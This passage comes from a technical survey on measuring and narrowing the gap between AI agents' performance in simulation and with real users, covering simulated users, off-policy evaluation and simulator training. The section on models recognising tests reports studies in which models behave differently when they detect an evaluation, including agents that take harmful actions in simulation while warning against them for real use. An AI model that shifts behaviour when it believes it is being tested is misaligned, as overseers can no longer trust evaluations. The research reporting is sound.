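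The fine-tuned simulator ranked the assistants correctly, but it also gave the role-play-trained assistant a 12-point gain that people didn't confirm. One possible reason is that the same judges provided both the training reward and the test scores, as in Yi and Song's study. Testing with a second simulator can expose a policy that has adapted too closely to the first, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement people will notice.

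When Suh and colleagues used larger, stronger models to role-play the user, the resulting assistants didn't improve significantly on a benchmark of real user requests. On the same benchmark, the advantage of training with a fine-tuned simulated user was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding. The choice of simulated user may therefore matter less when the task is mainly to solve a well-defined problem. The experiment involved no tools, so it doesn't show how a controller for a tool-using agent would perform.

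### Rebuilding users from recorded sessions

For coding agents, developers can build a simulator from a recorded session with a particular user. They can't simply resend the user's messages to a new agent, because a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. *SWE-Together* (2026) therefore uses a script that specifies when to send each recorded message. Four annotators compared the resulting sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of judgements. The 95% interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

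A simulated user's message can sound human and still be the wrong response to what the agent did. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) found that the script often had no suitable message when a new agent took a different path. In 96.1% of replays, the script let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in.

Their own simulator is based on what the user wanted. Language models read the recording and list the user's intents, the criteria for satisfying each one, and the conditions under which the user raises or drops it. For example, a user may want a bug fixed without the agent skipping the failing test, and may ask for a new test only after a feature works. After each turn by the new agent, a language model checks the criteria and conditions, updates each intent's state, and writes a reply in the user's style.

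Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 recorded sessions in three ways:

- *Replication* compares simulated replies with what the real user wrote at the same point. On a scale of 0 to 100, single replies scored 53.2 for similarity, against 51.3 for the SWE-Together script. Over three consecutive replies, the scores were 44.9 and 40.4.
- *Robustness* repeats the comparison after rewording the sessions and merging some of the user's turns. The average scores were 45.1 and 44.7, so the two simulators were about equal.
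- *Adaptation* replays each session with an agent told to repeat actions that the user had objected to, and with one told to avoid them. A good simulator should give the second agent a better score, based on the goals it meets and the number of messages the user has to send.

In the adaptation test, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions had a win rate of 66.3% with SWE-WhatIf. With the three competing simulators, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which was not significantly above chance. This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf reacts to a change in the agent's behaviour in the right direction. It doesn't show whether the reaction is the right size, because no real user worked with either of the new agents.

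The simulator's ranking of five coding models agreed with a public ranking based on real users' sessions on nine of the ten pairs of models. The published SWE-Together ranking agreed on eight, only one fewer. Kim and colleagues also built simulators of 16 developers from each developer's own sessions. The developers said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

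The remaining errors can make the agent's task either harder or easier. In 52.2% of replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested, which lowers the agent's score by adding messages. But the simulator also ignores new behaviour for which the recording contains no evidence. If a new agent fills the code with useless comments and the recorded user never mentioned comments, the simulated user won't object. A policy could therefore learn habits that irritate real developers without losing any reward.

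### When the model recognises a test

A language-model policy may also behave differently because it recognises the simulation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was judged more likely to be a test than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time. Models can therefore recognise tests when asked, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that such questions don't reveal whether a model noticed the test while doing the task. Interventions provide evidence that recognition changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which altering models' internal representations of being tested changed their safety-relevant behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation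 greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers, for almost all the models shown. Recognition can also make behaviour worse. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes agents that carried out harmful actions in a simulated environment while warning against them in the "real world". A simulator score could thus be too high or too low even if the simulated user behaved exactly like a real one. None of these experiments measures how recognition affects success at customer service or coding, so its contribution to the transfer gaps in this section is unknown.

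## How can the gap be measured and traced to its causes?

A transfer gap is a single number that combines the effects of the tools, the executor and the users. To reduce it, a developer needs to know how much each contributes. The developer can measure this by running the same policy through a series of tests, each of which replaces one more simulated part with the real one.

### Replacing one simulated part at a time

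A developer can trace the gap by running the policy on the same tasks, with the same measure, in four settings: a deterministic simulator, a simulator with random outcomes, the live executor with simulated users, and full real sessions. The drop in score after adding random outcomes estimates the effect of chance events, such as tool failures. The drop after switching to the live executor estimates the effect of errors in the simulated one, and the drop in full real sessions estimates the effect of real users. The three drops add up to the transfer gap. The third setting is needed because real sessions usually introduce the live executor and real users together, and without it the last drop would combine their effects.

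In an invented example, a session succeeds only if the tools work (probability 0.9), the executor carries out the policy's decisions (0.8) and the user gives the right details (0.7). In the deterministic simulator, all three always go well, so the policy scores 1. It scores 0.9 with realistic tool failures, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the live executor as well, and 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504 in real sessions. Making the same parts real in the reverse order gives different drops:

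| Part made real | Tools, executor, users | Users, executor, tools | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Executor | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.162 |
| Users | 0.216 | 0.300 | 0.257 |
| Total | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

Real users cause 30% of the sessions that would otherwise succeed to fail, but how much of the gap is attributed to them depends on the order in which the causes are counted. They account for failures in 30% of all sessions if counted first, but only 21.6% if counted last, because the other causes leave just 72% of sessions that would otherwise succeed.

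The order in which an analyst corrects the errors can change which cause looks largest. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, describe a shop that forecasts sales of $32, from 16 units at $2, and actually sells 10 units at $1. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to volume and $10 to price. The results differ because the two errors together produce $6 that neither would produce alone, and all of it is attributed to whichever error the analyst corrects first.

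Mei and Lin recommend averaging over all possible orders, as in the last column of the table above. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) notes that it takes 2ⁿ tests for *n* parts. A single sequence takes *n* + 1, so three parts need eight tests instead of four. With agents, some of these tests are hardly possible, because a real customer can't talk to a table of probabilities that stands in for the executor. A developer who can run only one sequence should therefore treat each drop as an estimate for that order.

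Replacing one part of an agent can also seem to change nothing because a later part makes little use of its output. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tested this on an agent that divides money among ten assets in a synthetic market. The agent detects whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, generates possible future returns and then chooses its investments. Giving it perfect knowledge of the market's condition changed its risk-adjusted return by only 0.041, with an interval of ±0.153. The detector may still have been inadequate, because the generator kept only 29% of the difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Alzahrani therefore records such results as "unresolved". The same problem would arise with the SymPy controller whose executor followed 6.5% of its suggestions, because even perfect readings of the session could hardly have changed the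 score.

### A game agent in three systems

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran a short sequence of this kind on a platform they built for research on the autonomous Internet of Things (AIoT), in which learning agents read sensors and control devices. The platform cost less than $400, not counting the computers. Their policy, a neural network that played the video game Breakout, was much simpler than a language-model agent, and its gap is easier to trace.

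In the simulator, the agent receives the game's image directly, and the game waits for each action. In the second system, the agent sees the game through a camera pointed at the screen, but the game still waits. In the fully real system, the game runs on another computer at 60 frames a second without waiting, and the agent plays through an emulated keyboard that holds each key down for 116 milliseconds.

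The researchers trained one agent in each system for 10 million steps, which took 0.3, 8.2 and 19.1 days. They then tested the simulator-trained agent in all three systems and each of the other two in its own. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Each score below is the mean of the middle half of the scores from 100 episodes.

| Tested in | Agent trained in the simulator | Agent trained in the same system |
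|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.61 | 11.61 |
| System with camera input | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| Fully real system | 0.021 | 0.49 |

The camera alone reduced the simulator-trained agent from far above human level to random play, although its image was only slightly blurred, darker and distorted. Adding the keyboard and real-time play then raised the score by 0.015, which is within the uncertainty. The score was already near zero, so this comparison couldn't show whether delays lower it. Results from the agents trained in place suggest that delays do lower performance, since their score was 0.16 lower in the fully real system than with the camera alone. Testing the simulator-trained agent with the simulator's image and real-time play would have measured the effect of delays on that agent, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run this test.

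The right-hand column also helps split the transfer gap of 11.59 into its two parts. The best agent tested in the fully real system scored 0.49, so the simulator-trained agent's real regret is at least 0.47. The other 11.1 is the difference between the score in the simulator and the best real score so far. Better training could raise that real score and so move some of the 11.1 into regret, since an average human scores 1 and the agent had only 10 million steps.

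Even a real-session score can depend on small details of the set-up. Moving the cropped camera image by five pixels reduced the scores of both agents trained with the camera to 0.02. The reported intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they cover variation between test episodes but not between training runs, and each system was trained only once.

### What can logs of past sessions show?

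Because real sessions are slow and risky, developers also try to judge a new policy from sessions that an older one controlled.

The simplest way to measure the gap is to replay logged sessions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes giving a new model the recorded tool results from a past investigation and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions at each step. This can show that two models interpret the same evidence differently. But if the new model calls a tool that the old one never called, the log has no result to return. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that logs omit work the old system rejected before queuing it, and that a live policy can change what work arrives later. For example, a support agent that closes cases too early will get more repeat calls, which a replay of last month's calls can't include.

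In shadow mode, the new policy receives data from live sessions and records what it would do, while the existing controller still makes every decision. Because the inputs are real, the developer can find out whether the new policy misreads messages, takes too long or meets unfamiliar states. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) proposes using this stage to estimate how often the new policy chooses differently from the existing controller, as well as the new policy's expected cost and coverage.

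When the policies disagree, shadow mode can't show what the new policy's action would have led to, because only the old policy's action is carried out. If the policies disagree independently on 10% of turns in 17-turn sessions, 83% of sessions will contain at least one disagreement. After the first disagreement, the new policy would probably have produced a different session, so only about half of the logged turns are situations it would certainly have reached.

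Shadow mode can still catch faults that earlier tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software updates for robots and similar agents, tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Only shadow mode revealed unstable retries, which depended on live timing. However, the study reports its counts per random seed, so its "live" conditions were probably simulated too.

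Off-policy evaluation goes further and estimates the new policy's score from the old policy's results. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged sessions that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a session is

w = ∏ₜ πₑ(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ)

where πₑ is the new policy, π_b is the one that produced the logs, aₜ is the action at turn *t* and hₜ is the history up to that point.

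Suppose the old policy asked a clarifying question with probability 0.25 and otherwise acted immediately, while the new policy always asks. Sessions with a question get a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and the rest get a weight of zero. If the old policy asked in 50 of 200 sessions and 35 of those 50 succeeded, the new policy's estimated success rate is 4 × 35/200 = 70%.

Reweighting requires the probability of each action the old controller took, which most logs don't contain. If that controller followed a fixed rule and never took a certain action, such as asking a question, the logs have no examples of that action to reweight. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that collecting more logs from the same policy then doesn't guarantee that the estimate approaches the true value. The developer has to add some randomness to the live controller's choices and record the probability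 of each action it takes.

Some researchers reconstruct missing probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) trained a model to predict which tools and conversational styles a health coach would choose. The model's tool probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.157. Estimating the 0.25 in our example as 0.40, an error of about that size, would lower the weight from 4 to 2.5 and the estimated success rate from 70% to 44%. The study evaluates single turns and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

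The method is harder to use on long sessions because the weights multiply with each decision. With ten decisions like the one above, only about one session in a million would match the new policy throughout, and it would get a weight of about a million. The method is much more practical for small policy changes. If the old controller takes the new policy's preferred action 90% of the time, then 17% of 17-turn sessions match completely, each with a weight of 6, and a thousand logged sessions give a usable estimate. When the executor itself is the policy, an action is a whole text, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that whether its probability can be calculated reliably depends on details of the model provider's interface.

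*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* avoids the weights by running the new policy in a learned simulator, which brings back the coverage problem.

### Building and checking a simulator from one real attempt

Logs can also provide the facts for a simulator and a standard to check it against. Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, manage two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts in October 2026. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it produced two lamps.

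Memphis is a simulation of the first two shifts, built from the chats, in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. A file lists what the workers saw, such as a shop with five folding phone stands that could hold lights. It also contains values for things nobody saw, such as another shop's stock, which are drawn at random from plausible ranges for each seed. An early version was too easy, partly because the simulated workers made only trivial mistakes. A separate program now randomly chooses when a worker makes a mistake and what kind it is, using rates based on the chats. The language model's instructions also tell it to make other setbacks as frequent as they were in Cairo.

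To check the result, other model instances read ten simulated trials and counted how often each of eight kinds of setback could have happened and how often it did. The 90% intervals for the real and simulated rates overlapped for all but two kinds, which are in the first two rows below.

| Setback | Real attempt | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shop can't supply an item when first asked | 12 of 19 (63%) | 289 of 348 (83%) |
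| Long car ride takes longer than the app's estimate | 4 of 6 (67%) | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Technician or shop misses a promised wiring time | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of a match when the real count is so small. With three missed times out of five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 85%. The simulated rate of 23% is below that range, and the intervals overlap only because the simulated one runs from 13% to 39%. Ahmed and Khalil found that all six simulated missed times came from one shop. The wiring technicians kept all 20 of their promises because the file gave them no chance of being late. Narrowing the real interval to ±10 points would take about 65 cases, or 13 attempts like this one. The rates in the simulator's instructions came from the same chats, so a close match would show that the simulator follows its instructions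 but wouldn't show that another week in Cairo would go the same way.

In ordinary trials, 67.3% of the simulator's log entries that name at least one business name only businesses from the 23 that the workers or the model had dealt with in reality. The figure is 75.1% for trials in which the agent got a page of advice on buying and wiring parts. These coverage figures don't measure how much of Cairo the simulator covers or how accurate it is. They also overstate coverage, since they count mentions instead of decisions, and 59 of the values listed for those 23 businesses were random draws.

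Memphis doesn't yet provide a measurement of the transfer gap. Without the advice, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp in the two simulated shifts, and the real attempt had produced none by that point. But there was only one real attempt, its model used more reasoning effort, and it had three shifts left. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that there is no evidence yet on whether an agent that does well in Memphis would also do well with real people.

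### How many real sessions are enough?

Running a fixed, deterministic policy 50 times on one task in a deterministic simulator produces the same session 50 times. If that session succeeds, treating the 50 successes as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of 93% to 100% for the success rate, even though the developer has made only one observation. The only way to learn more from such a simulator is to add different tasks.

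Real sessions vary, so repeating them does add information. Suppose a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 independent sessions. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for success rates that works well with small samples, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of sessions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, it runs from 46% to 72%. If the policy's simulator score is exactly 90%, its transfer gap is 30 points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 44. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many real sessions. More simulated runs wouldn't narrow it at all.

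The simulator's numbers are uncertain too. In the SymPy example from the first section, the builder used a pass rate of 60% and calculated an optimum of 7 points. If that rate came from 30 passes in 50 logged patches, it has the same interval of 46% to 72%, and the optimum could be anywhere from 5.5 to 7.9. Solving the simulator again wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because the answer would be exactly 7 every time. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building many simulators from resampled copies of the logs and choosing the method with the best average score across them. The paper studies methods that keep learning after deployment, which standard off-policy evaluation can't score. When the logs were short, selection with a single simulator tended to favour methods that explored too little, and using many simulators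 lowered the average regret. This approach addresses only the uncertainty from limited data. It doesn't correct errors that all the simulators share, such as treating a passed test as proof of a correct patch.

Sessions are often not independent. Suppose the 50 sessions are five attempts at each of ten tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent sessions, so the 50 sessions carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The interval widens to between 37% and 79%. The same happens when several sessions come from one customer or one codebase. A common solution is to resample whole groups when calculating an interval. Ahmed and Khalil did this when they pooled three rounds of trials that used the same five seeds. They found that the page of advice added 8.5 lamps per trial, with an interval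 of 6.9 to 10.1.

Testing both policies on the same tasks can make a comparison more precise. Suppose two policies each attempt the same 50 tasks once in real sessions, and the first solves 30 and the second 38. If we treat these as separate samples, the difference of 16 points has a 95% interval of about −2 to 34. Now suppose both policies solved 29 of the tasks, neither solved 11, the first alone solved one, and the second alone solved nine. Comparing the results task by task narrows the interval to about 4 to 28, because the difficulty of each task affects both policies. Simulated tests can also use the same random events for both policies, as Alzahrani did with identical market histories. A real customer can't bring the same problem to each policy as a new problem, so a live test has to assign customers to policies at random and needs more customers.

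Matching the tasks also matters when comparing the simulator with real sessions. If the simulated tasks are easier, some of the measured gap comes from the choice of tasks, and changing the policy or the simulator's mechanics will not remove that part.

### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

A simulator can misjudge the average performance of policies and still rank them correctly, as one did for eight robot policies in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The ranking can fail if the errors favour some policies over others. *Causal Judge Evaluation* gives the example of a scoring method that overestimates the quality of responses that flatter the user.

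Several measures compare the simulator's ranking of policies with the ranking from real sessions. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which both pick the same winner. Spearman correlation compares the positions of all the policies in the two rankings. The mean maximum rank violation also accounts for the size of each mistake. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real scores among the wrongly ordered pairs that include that policy, then averages these differences across policies. In the ten-step task, where the simulator reversed the order of all three policies, the differences are 0.277, 0.161 and 0.277, which average 0.238. None of these measures directly gives the real regret, which is the loss from deploying the simulator's top policy instead of the best one and is 0.277 in this task.

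Rankings of a few policies are unreliable. *H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark with four methods per task, pools its 16 results across tasks because correlations within a task would be unstable. But pooling can make a simulator look better than it is. If its scores are lower on harder tasks, they will correlate with real results even if they don't rank the methods correctly within each task.

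The ranking from real sessions may also be wrong. If two policies have true success rates of 65% and 60% and each gets 50 independent sessions, the worse one will solve more tasks about 27% of the time. A disagreement between the simulator and a test of that size is therefore weak evidence against the simulator. Separate intervals for each policy don't establish which is better, as *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) notes about its own 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy, so the developer needs an interval for the difference between the two success rates.

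Some of the best evidence on whether simulations rank language-model agents in the same order as real sessions comes from Nubank, a digital bank that tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a card-delivery agent, all of which had already served real customers. For each version, a language model checked 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for five kinds of failure. The versions' real and simulated scores correlated strongly. However, four versions can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match in ranking would occur by chance 4% of the time. Because the same model scored both sets of conversations, any bias toward one version could also have raised the agreement. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

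Nubank then tested its choices on live customers. An agent developed with the simulator's help increased the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points over its predecessor. Nubank later used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for that agent, and the new model raised the share by a further 8.8 points. These results show that the simulator helped Nubank find better agents, but not how many good candidates it led Nubank to reject, because those were never tested on customers.

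## When does training in simulation carry over to real sessions?

Nubank used its simulator to choose between finished agents. Training an agent in simulation is riskier, because the agent learns from every simulated response and can come to rely on the simulator's errors. Even so, in one comparison, an agent trained with simulated search did better on real search tasks than one trained with a live search engine.

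### A search agent trained on invented facts

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a simulator, a language model trained to predict what an environment returns after each action, such as a terminal's output or a page of search results. To train search agents, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts. One world includes a ranking of 2029 smartphones, with real brands but invented models. When the agent sends a query, the simulator writes search results that fit the database. Because the facts are invented, the agent can't answer from memory and has to search.

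The team tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the web. The main measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it finds. The model that both agents started from scored 34.0%. Training in the fictional worlds raised the score to 50.3%, and training with live search raised it to 45.6%. The comparison covers the first 60 training steps.

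Both agents reduced their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per task, but the agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search went down to 1.5. The simulator had instructions to keep complete answers out of the short text under each search result, so its agent had to open pages to find them. A live search engine often puts the answer in that text, so the agent trained on it learned to skip the page. Skipping pages saves effort on simple questions, but it probably leaves gaps when the agent has to fill in a large table.

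F1 doesn't include a penalty for the extra pages. The agent trained in simulation makes about 7.5 calls per task, while the agent trained on live search makes about 5. If each call lowered the score by more than 1.9 points of F1, the agent trained on live search would do better.

The 4.7-point lead over live training is also less certain than the 16.3-point improvement over the starting model. If single-task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors and the improvement is more than 5. Live training might also have caught up after step 60.

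Training in simulation without special instructions did much less for agents that use software tools. On MCPMark, a test of 127 tasks with services such as GitHub and Notion, it raised success from 21.5% to 24.6%, or about four tasks. On a second test, Tool Decathlon, it lowered success from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the simulator had instructions to inject errors, split results over several pages and hold back intermediate results, the agents reached 33.8% and 36.1% on the two tests. These instructions also specified which final state counted as success, so the simulator had more information as well as being more difficult, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

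### Why can the real score be higher?

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) trained a robot hand in simulation on eight tasks, such as picking up a credit card and pouring a ball from one cup into another. Its method, SCORE, did better on hardware than in the simulator, while two other methods did badly on hardware despite fairly high simulated scores.

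| Policy | Success in simulator | Success on hardware | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.8% | 37.8% | −36.0 points |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% | −13.7 points |
| RialTo | 62.4% | 26.9% | 35.5 points |
| FPO | 61.8% | 17.8% | 44.0 points |

The starting policy imitates human demonstrations on the real robot. FPO then trains it in the simulator without restrictions, while RialTo adds a penalty for departing from demonstrated actions. SCORE leaves the starting policy, which turns random noise into an action, unchanged. It learns which noise to feed the policy and makes a small correction to the resulting action, so its actions stay close to those the starting policy could already produce.

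Yu and colleagues attribute the higher hardware scores to the simulator's wide random variation in object positions and physical properties. The hardware tests also used an easier, narrower range of starting positions on five of the tasks. On those five, SCORE scored 18.6 points higher on hardware than in simulation. On the three tasks with the same range in both settings, it scored only 5.4 points higher, which could easily be chance in 59 hardware trials.

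Starting positions can't explain FPO's failure, since on the same three tasks its success fell from 89.5% to 35.0%. In the task where the robot has to push a ball into a goal, FPO succeeded in 91.1% of simulated attempts and SCORE in 50.4%, but on hardware FPO succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts and SCORE in 9 of 15. A developer choosing between them by simulated scores would have deployed the policy that did worse on hardware. FPO had learned to hit the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics.

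SCORE's restriction also limits what it can learn. A policy that had only grasped cups never learned to pinch a carrot, because pinching wasn't among its actions. In a cube-lifting task, SCORE reached 40% success when all 110 demonstrations were smooth. When 40 of them instead showed a miss or a drop followed by a recovery, it reached 100%, although the starting policy was no better. A similarly restricted controller around a language model would choose only among moves that the executor already makes in real sessions, so the logs would need to include recoveries from mistakes as well as easy successes.

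### Varying the simulator at random

The easiest way to narrow the gap is what roboticists call domain randomization, which needs no real sessions. The developer chooses a range for each simulator setting, such as a tool's failure rate or a user's patience, draws new values for every simulated session, and trains the policy to get the best average score. A stricter version trains the policy to get the best score under the worst-case values in those ranges.

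In the ten-step task, policy A never checks its work and policy B checks every step. Suppose that the simulator draws each session's failure probability from three equally likely values, and that the agent can also hand the task to a person at the start for a fixed 0.5 points.

| Failure probability per step | A: never check | B: check all steps | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.951 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
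| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.424 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.535 | 0.733 | 0.500 |

Training for the average selects B, which is the right choice if the real failure probability is 0.05. B then scores 0.875 in real sessions, compared with 0.733 in the simulator. Its transfer gap is negative because the simulator included much harder sessions.

If the real probability is 0.005, B's transfer gap is still negative, at −0.167, but A would score 0.051 more than B. B is robust, since it does reasonably well under many conditions, but it loses points on checks that this system hardly needs. A policy trained for the worst case is even more cautious. It hands over every task, because handing over scores 0.5, while B scores 0.424 when steps fail a quarter of the time. At the true rate of 0.05, this loses 0.375 points per task. Anand and colleagues make the general point that robustness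 doesn't guarantee the best real performance.

This remedy therefore reduces performance as well as requiring extra computing, and the size of both effects depends on the ranges. Benjamin Recht, in *Reticulating Splines*, a post from his graduate seminar on feedback and learning, asks what the right distribution for a surface's friction would even be. A builder choosing a distribution for customers' patience has the same problem. A controller can avoid some of the lost performance if its state records how many steps have failed so far, because it can then check less often when few have failed.

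### Fitting the simulator to real data

Developers can use real sessions to replace guessed ranges with estimates. They record how the live system responds to each action, adjust the simulator until its responses match, and test the simulator on held-out sessions. Besides the cost of collecting data, this method has a weakness that more logs of the same kind can't fix.

Suppose someone building a simulator rates a customer's frustration as *x*, and the logged agent always apologises in proportion to it, by an amount *u* = 0.5*x*. The logs show that frustration halves each turn. The builder models the next turn's frustration as *ax* − *bu*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, apologies cause the whole drop. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, frustration fades by itself and apologies have no effect. Both models fit the logs perfectly, but under a new policy that never apologises, frustration stays constant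 in the first model and still halves each turn in the second.

Recht describes the general version of this problem for robots, which usually run with their low-level controllers switched on for safety. When a controller's actions depend only on the state, the data can't separate the effect of the action from what would have happened anyway. To separate the two, the agent's developer would have to vary the apologies at random in live sessions, as off-policy evaluation also requires.

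### Correcting the simulator where a policy goes

Fitting reduces the average error over the collected data, while a policy may exploit a rare error that hardly affects the average. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore choose the simulator that minimizes

max over π of | Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π) |

This is the largest difference, across all policies, between a policy's simulator score and its real-session score. It is the *d* in the earlier bound of 2*d* on the real regret of the simulator's optimal policy, so reducing it also tightens that bound.

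Nobody can test every policy to find the largest difference. But Dann and colleagues prove that, if values change smoothly between neighbouring states, the difference is at most a constant times the greatest total error that any policy can collect along its path. Finding the policy that collects the most error is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the simulator's error at each step is the reward. The method repeats four steps:

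1. Fit a simulator to the real data collected so far.
2. Train a second model, the critic, to tell real next states from simulated ones, which shows where the simulator is wrong.
3. Train a data-collection policy to seek out those errors.
4. Run that policy in the real system, add the new data and start again.

In a small demonstration, an agent had to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind pushed it down. The initial data contained too little about the gap for the simulator to predict the wind. The critic detected the error, and the next rounds collected data in the gap.

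On five control problems, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where the dynamics change sharply. This comparison favors the method, because the standard simulator trained only on the initial data, which under-represented those regions. A fairer second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the real system. New policies trained only in the new method's simulators then came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks. Those trained only in the standard simulators, whose data came from a policy that simply sought reward, failed on three.

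The "real" system in these tests was a physics simulator, where a million steps take little time. At 17 turns per agent session, a million steps would require about 59,000 sessions, or 15 days at the rate of Paul's local model. The data-collection policy is also designed to seek situations that the simulator predicts badly. With real customers, a developer would have to restrict what the policy can try, so some of the simulator's errors would go undetected.

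### Adjusting the simulator by real performance

Two-level training adjusts the simulator so that policies trained in it score well in the real system, rather than to make the simulator more accurate. In Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, the inner level trains a policy in the simulator. The outer level runs that policy in the real system, calculates which change to the simulator's settings would have led to a better policy, and adjusts the settings slightly in that direction. The inner level then trains again.

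Let θ be the simulator's settings, such as a failure rate, and φ the parameters of the policy trained in it. The outer level needs to know how the real score changes with θ:

dJᵣ/dθ = (dφ/dθ)ᵀ · dJᵣ/dφ

The first factor is how the trained policy would change if the simulator changed slightly. Anand and colleagues derive it from the condition that training has converged, so they don't have to retrain the policy for every possible change. The last factor is how the real score changes with the policy. The outer level estimates this from real runs.

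One test of two-level training used a simulated drone that has to hover at a given point, with a second copy of the same simulator standing in for the real drone. The training simulator started with half the drone's true mass, and the policy it produced hovered in the wrong place. Two-level training corrected this, although the mass it settled on was still wrong. The result fits the earlier condition that a simulator only has to rank the best action first. But fine-tuning the policy directly on the "real" system also reduced the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting the simulator is better.

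Besides repeated real runs, the method needs heavy computation, and it finds only a local optimum. It also requires a policy that changes smoothly with the simulator's settings, and a policy computed by dynamic programming doesn't. In the ten-step task, the simulator's optimal policy is A for every failure probability up to about 0.0106 and B above it. Raising the probability slightly from zero leaves the policy unchanged, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the probability. For a controller this small, a developer can instead compute the simulator's optimal policy for a few failure probabilities and compare the resulting policies in real sessions.

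A simulator tuned this way may be useless for predicting scores. The earlier ten-step simulator, for example, led to the right policy even though its failure probability was badly wrong.

### Calibrating simulated users

For simulated users, developers collect real conversations and measure the habits that affect the agent's choices, such as how often customers give every detail unprompted. They then fine-tune or prompt the user simulator to match those habits. They also check that an agent succeeds about as often with simulated users as with real ones on tasks not used for the tuning. They do this because a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini more realistic made its predictions of success worse.

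Calibration may take relatively few conversations if its purpose is to choose a policy. In the earlier example, an agent that always asks for missing details scores 0.85, and one that never asks succeeds only when the customer gives everything unprompted. Asking is therefore better whenever fewer than 85% of customers give everything unprompted. If 30 of 50 recorded customers do, the 95% interval for the share runs from 46% to 72%. The interval is wide, but all of it is below 85%, so the 50 conversations are enough to choose the agent that asks.

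Estimating how often the agent will succeed takes far more data. The developer also has to repeat the work for other groups of customers, and perhaps for each new agent, since people respond differently to different agents.

### Training on live sessions

Cursor trains Composer live, with real users in place of simulated ones. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Before deploying a new version, Cursor runs its test suites to check whether the model performs much worse. It keeps the cycles short so that the data come from nearly the same model it is training.

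Jackson and colleagues report three changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5, in which some users got the new version and others the old one:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
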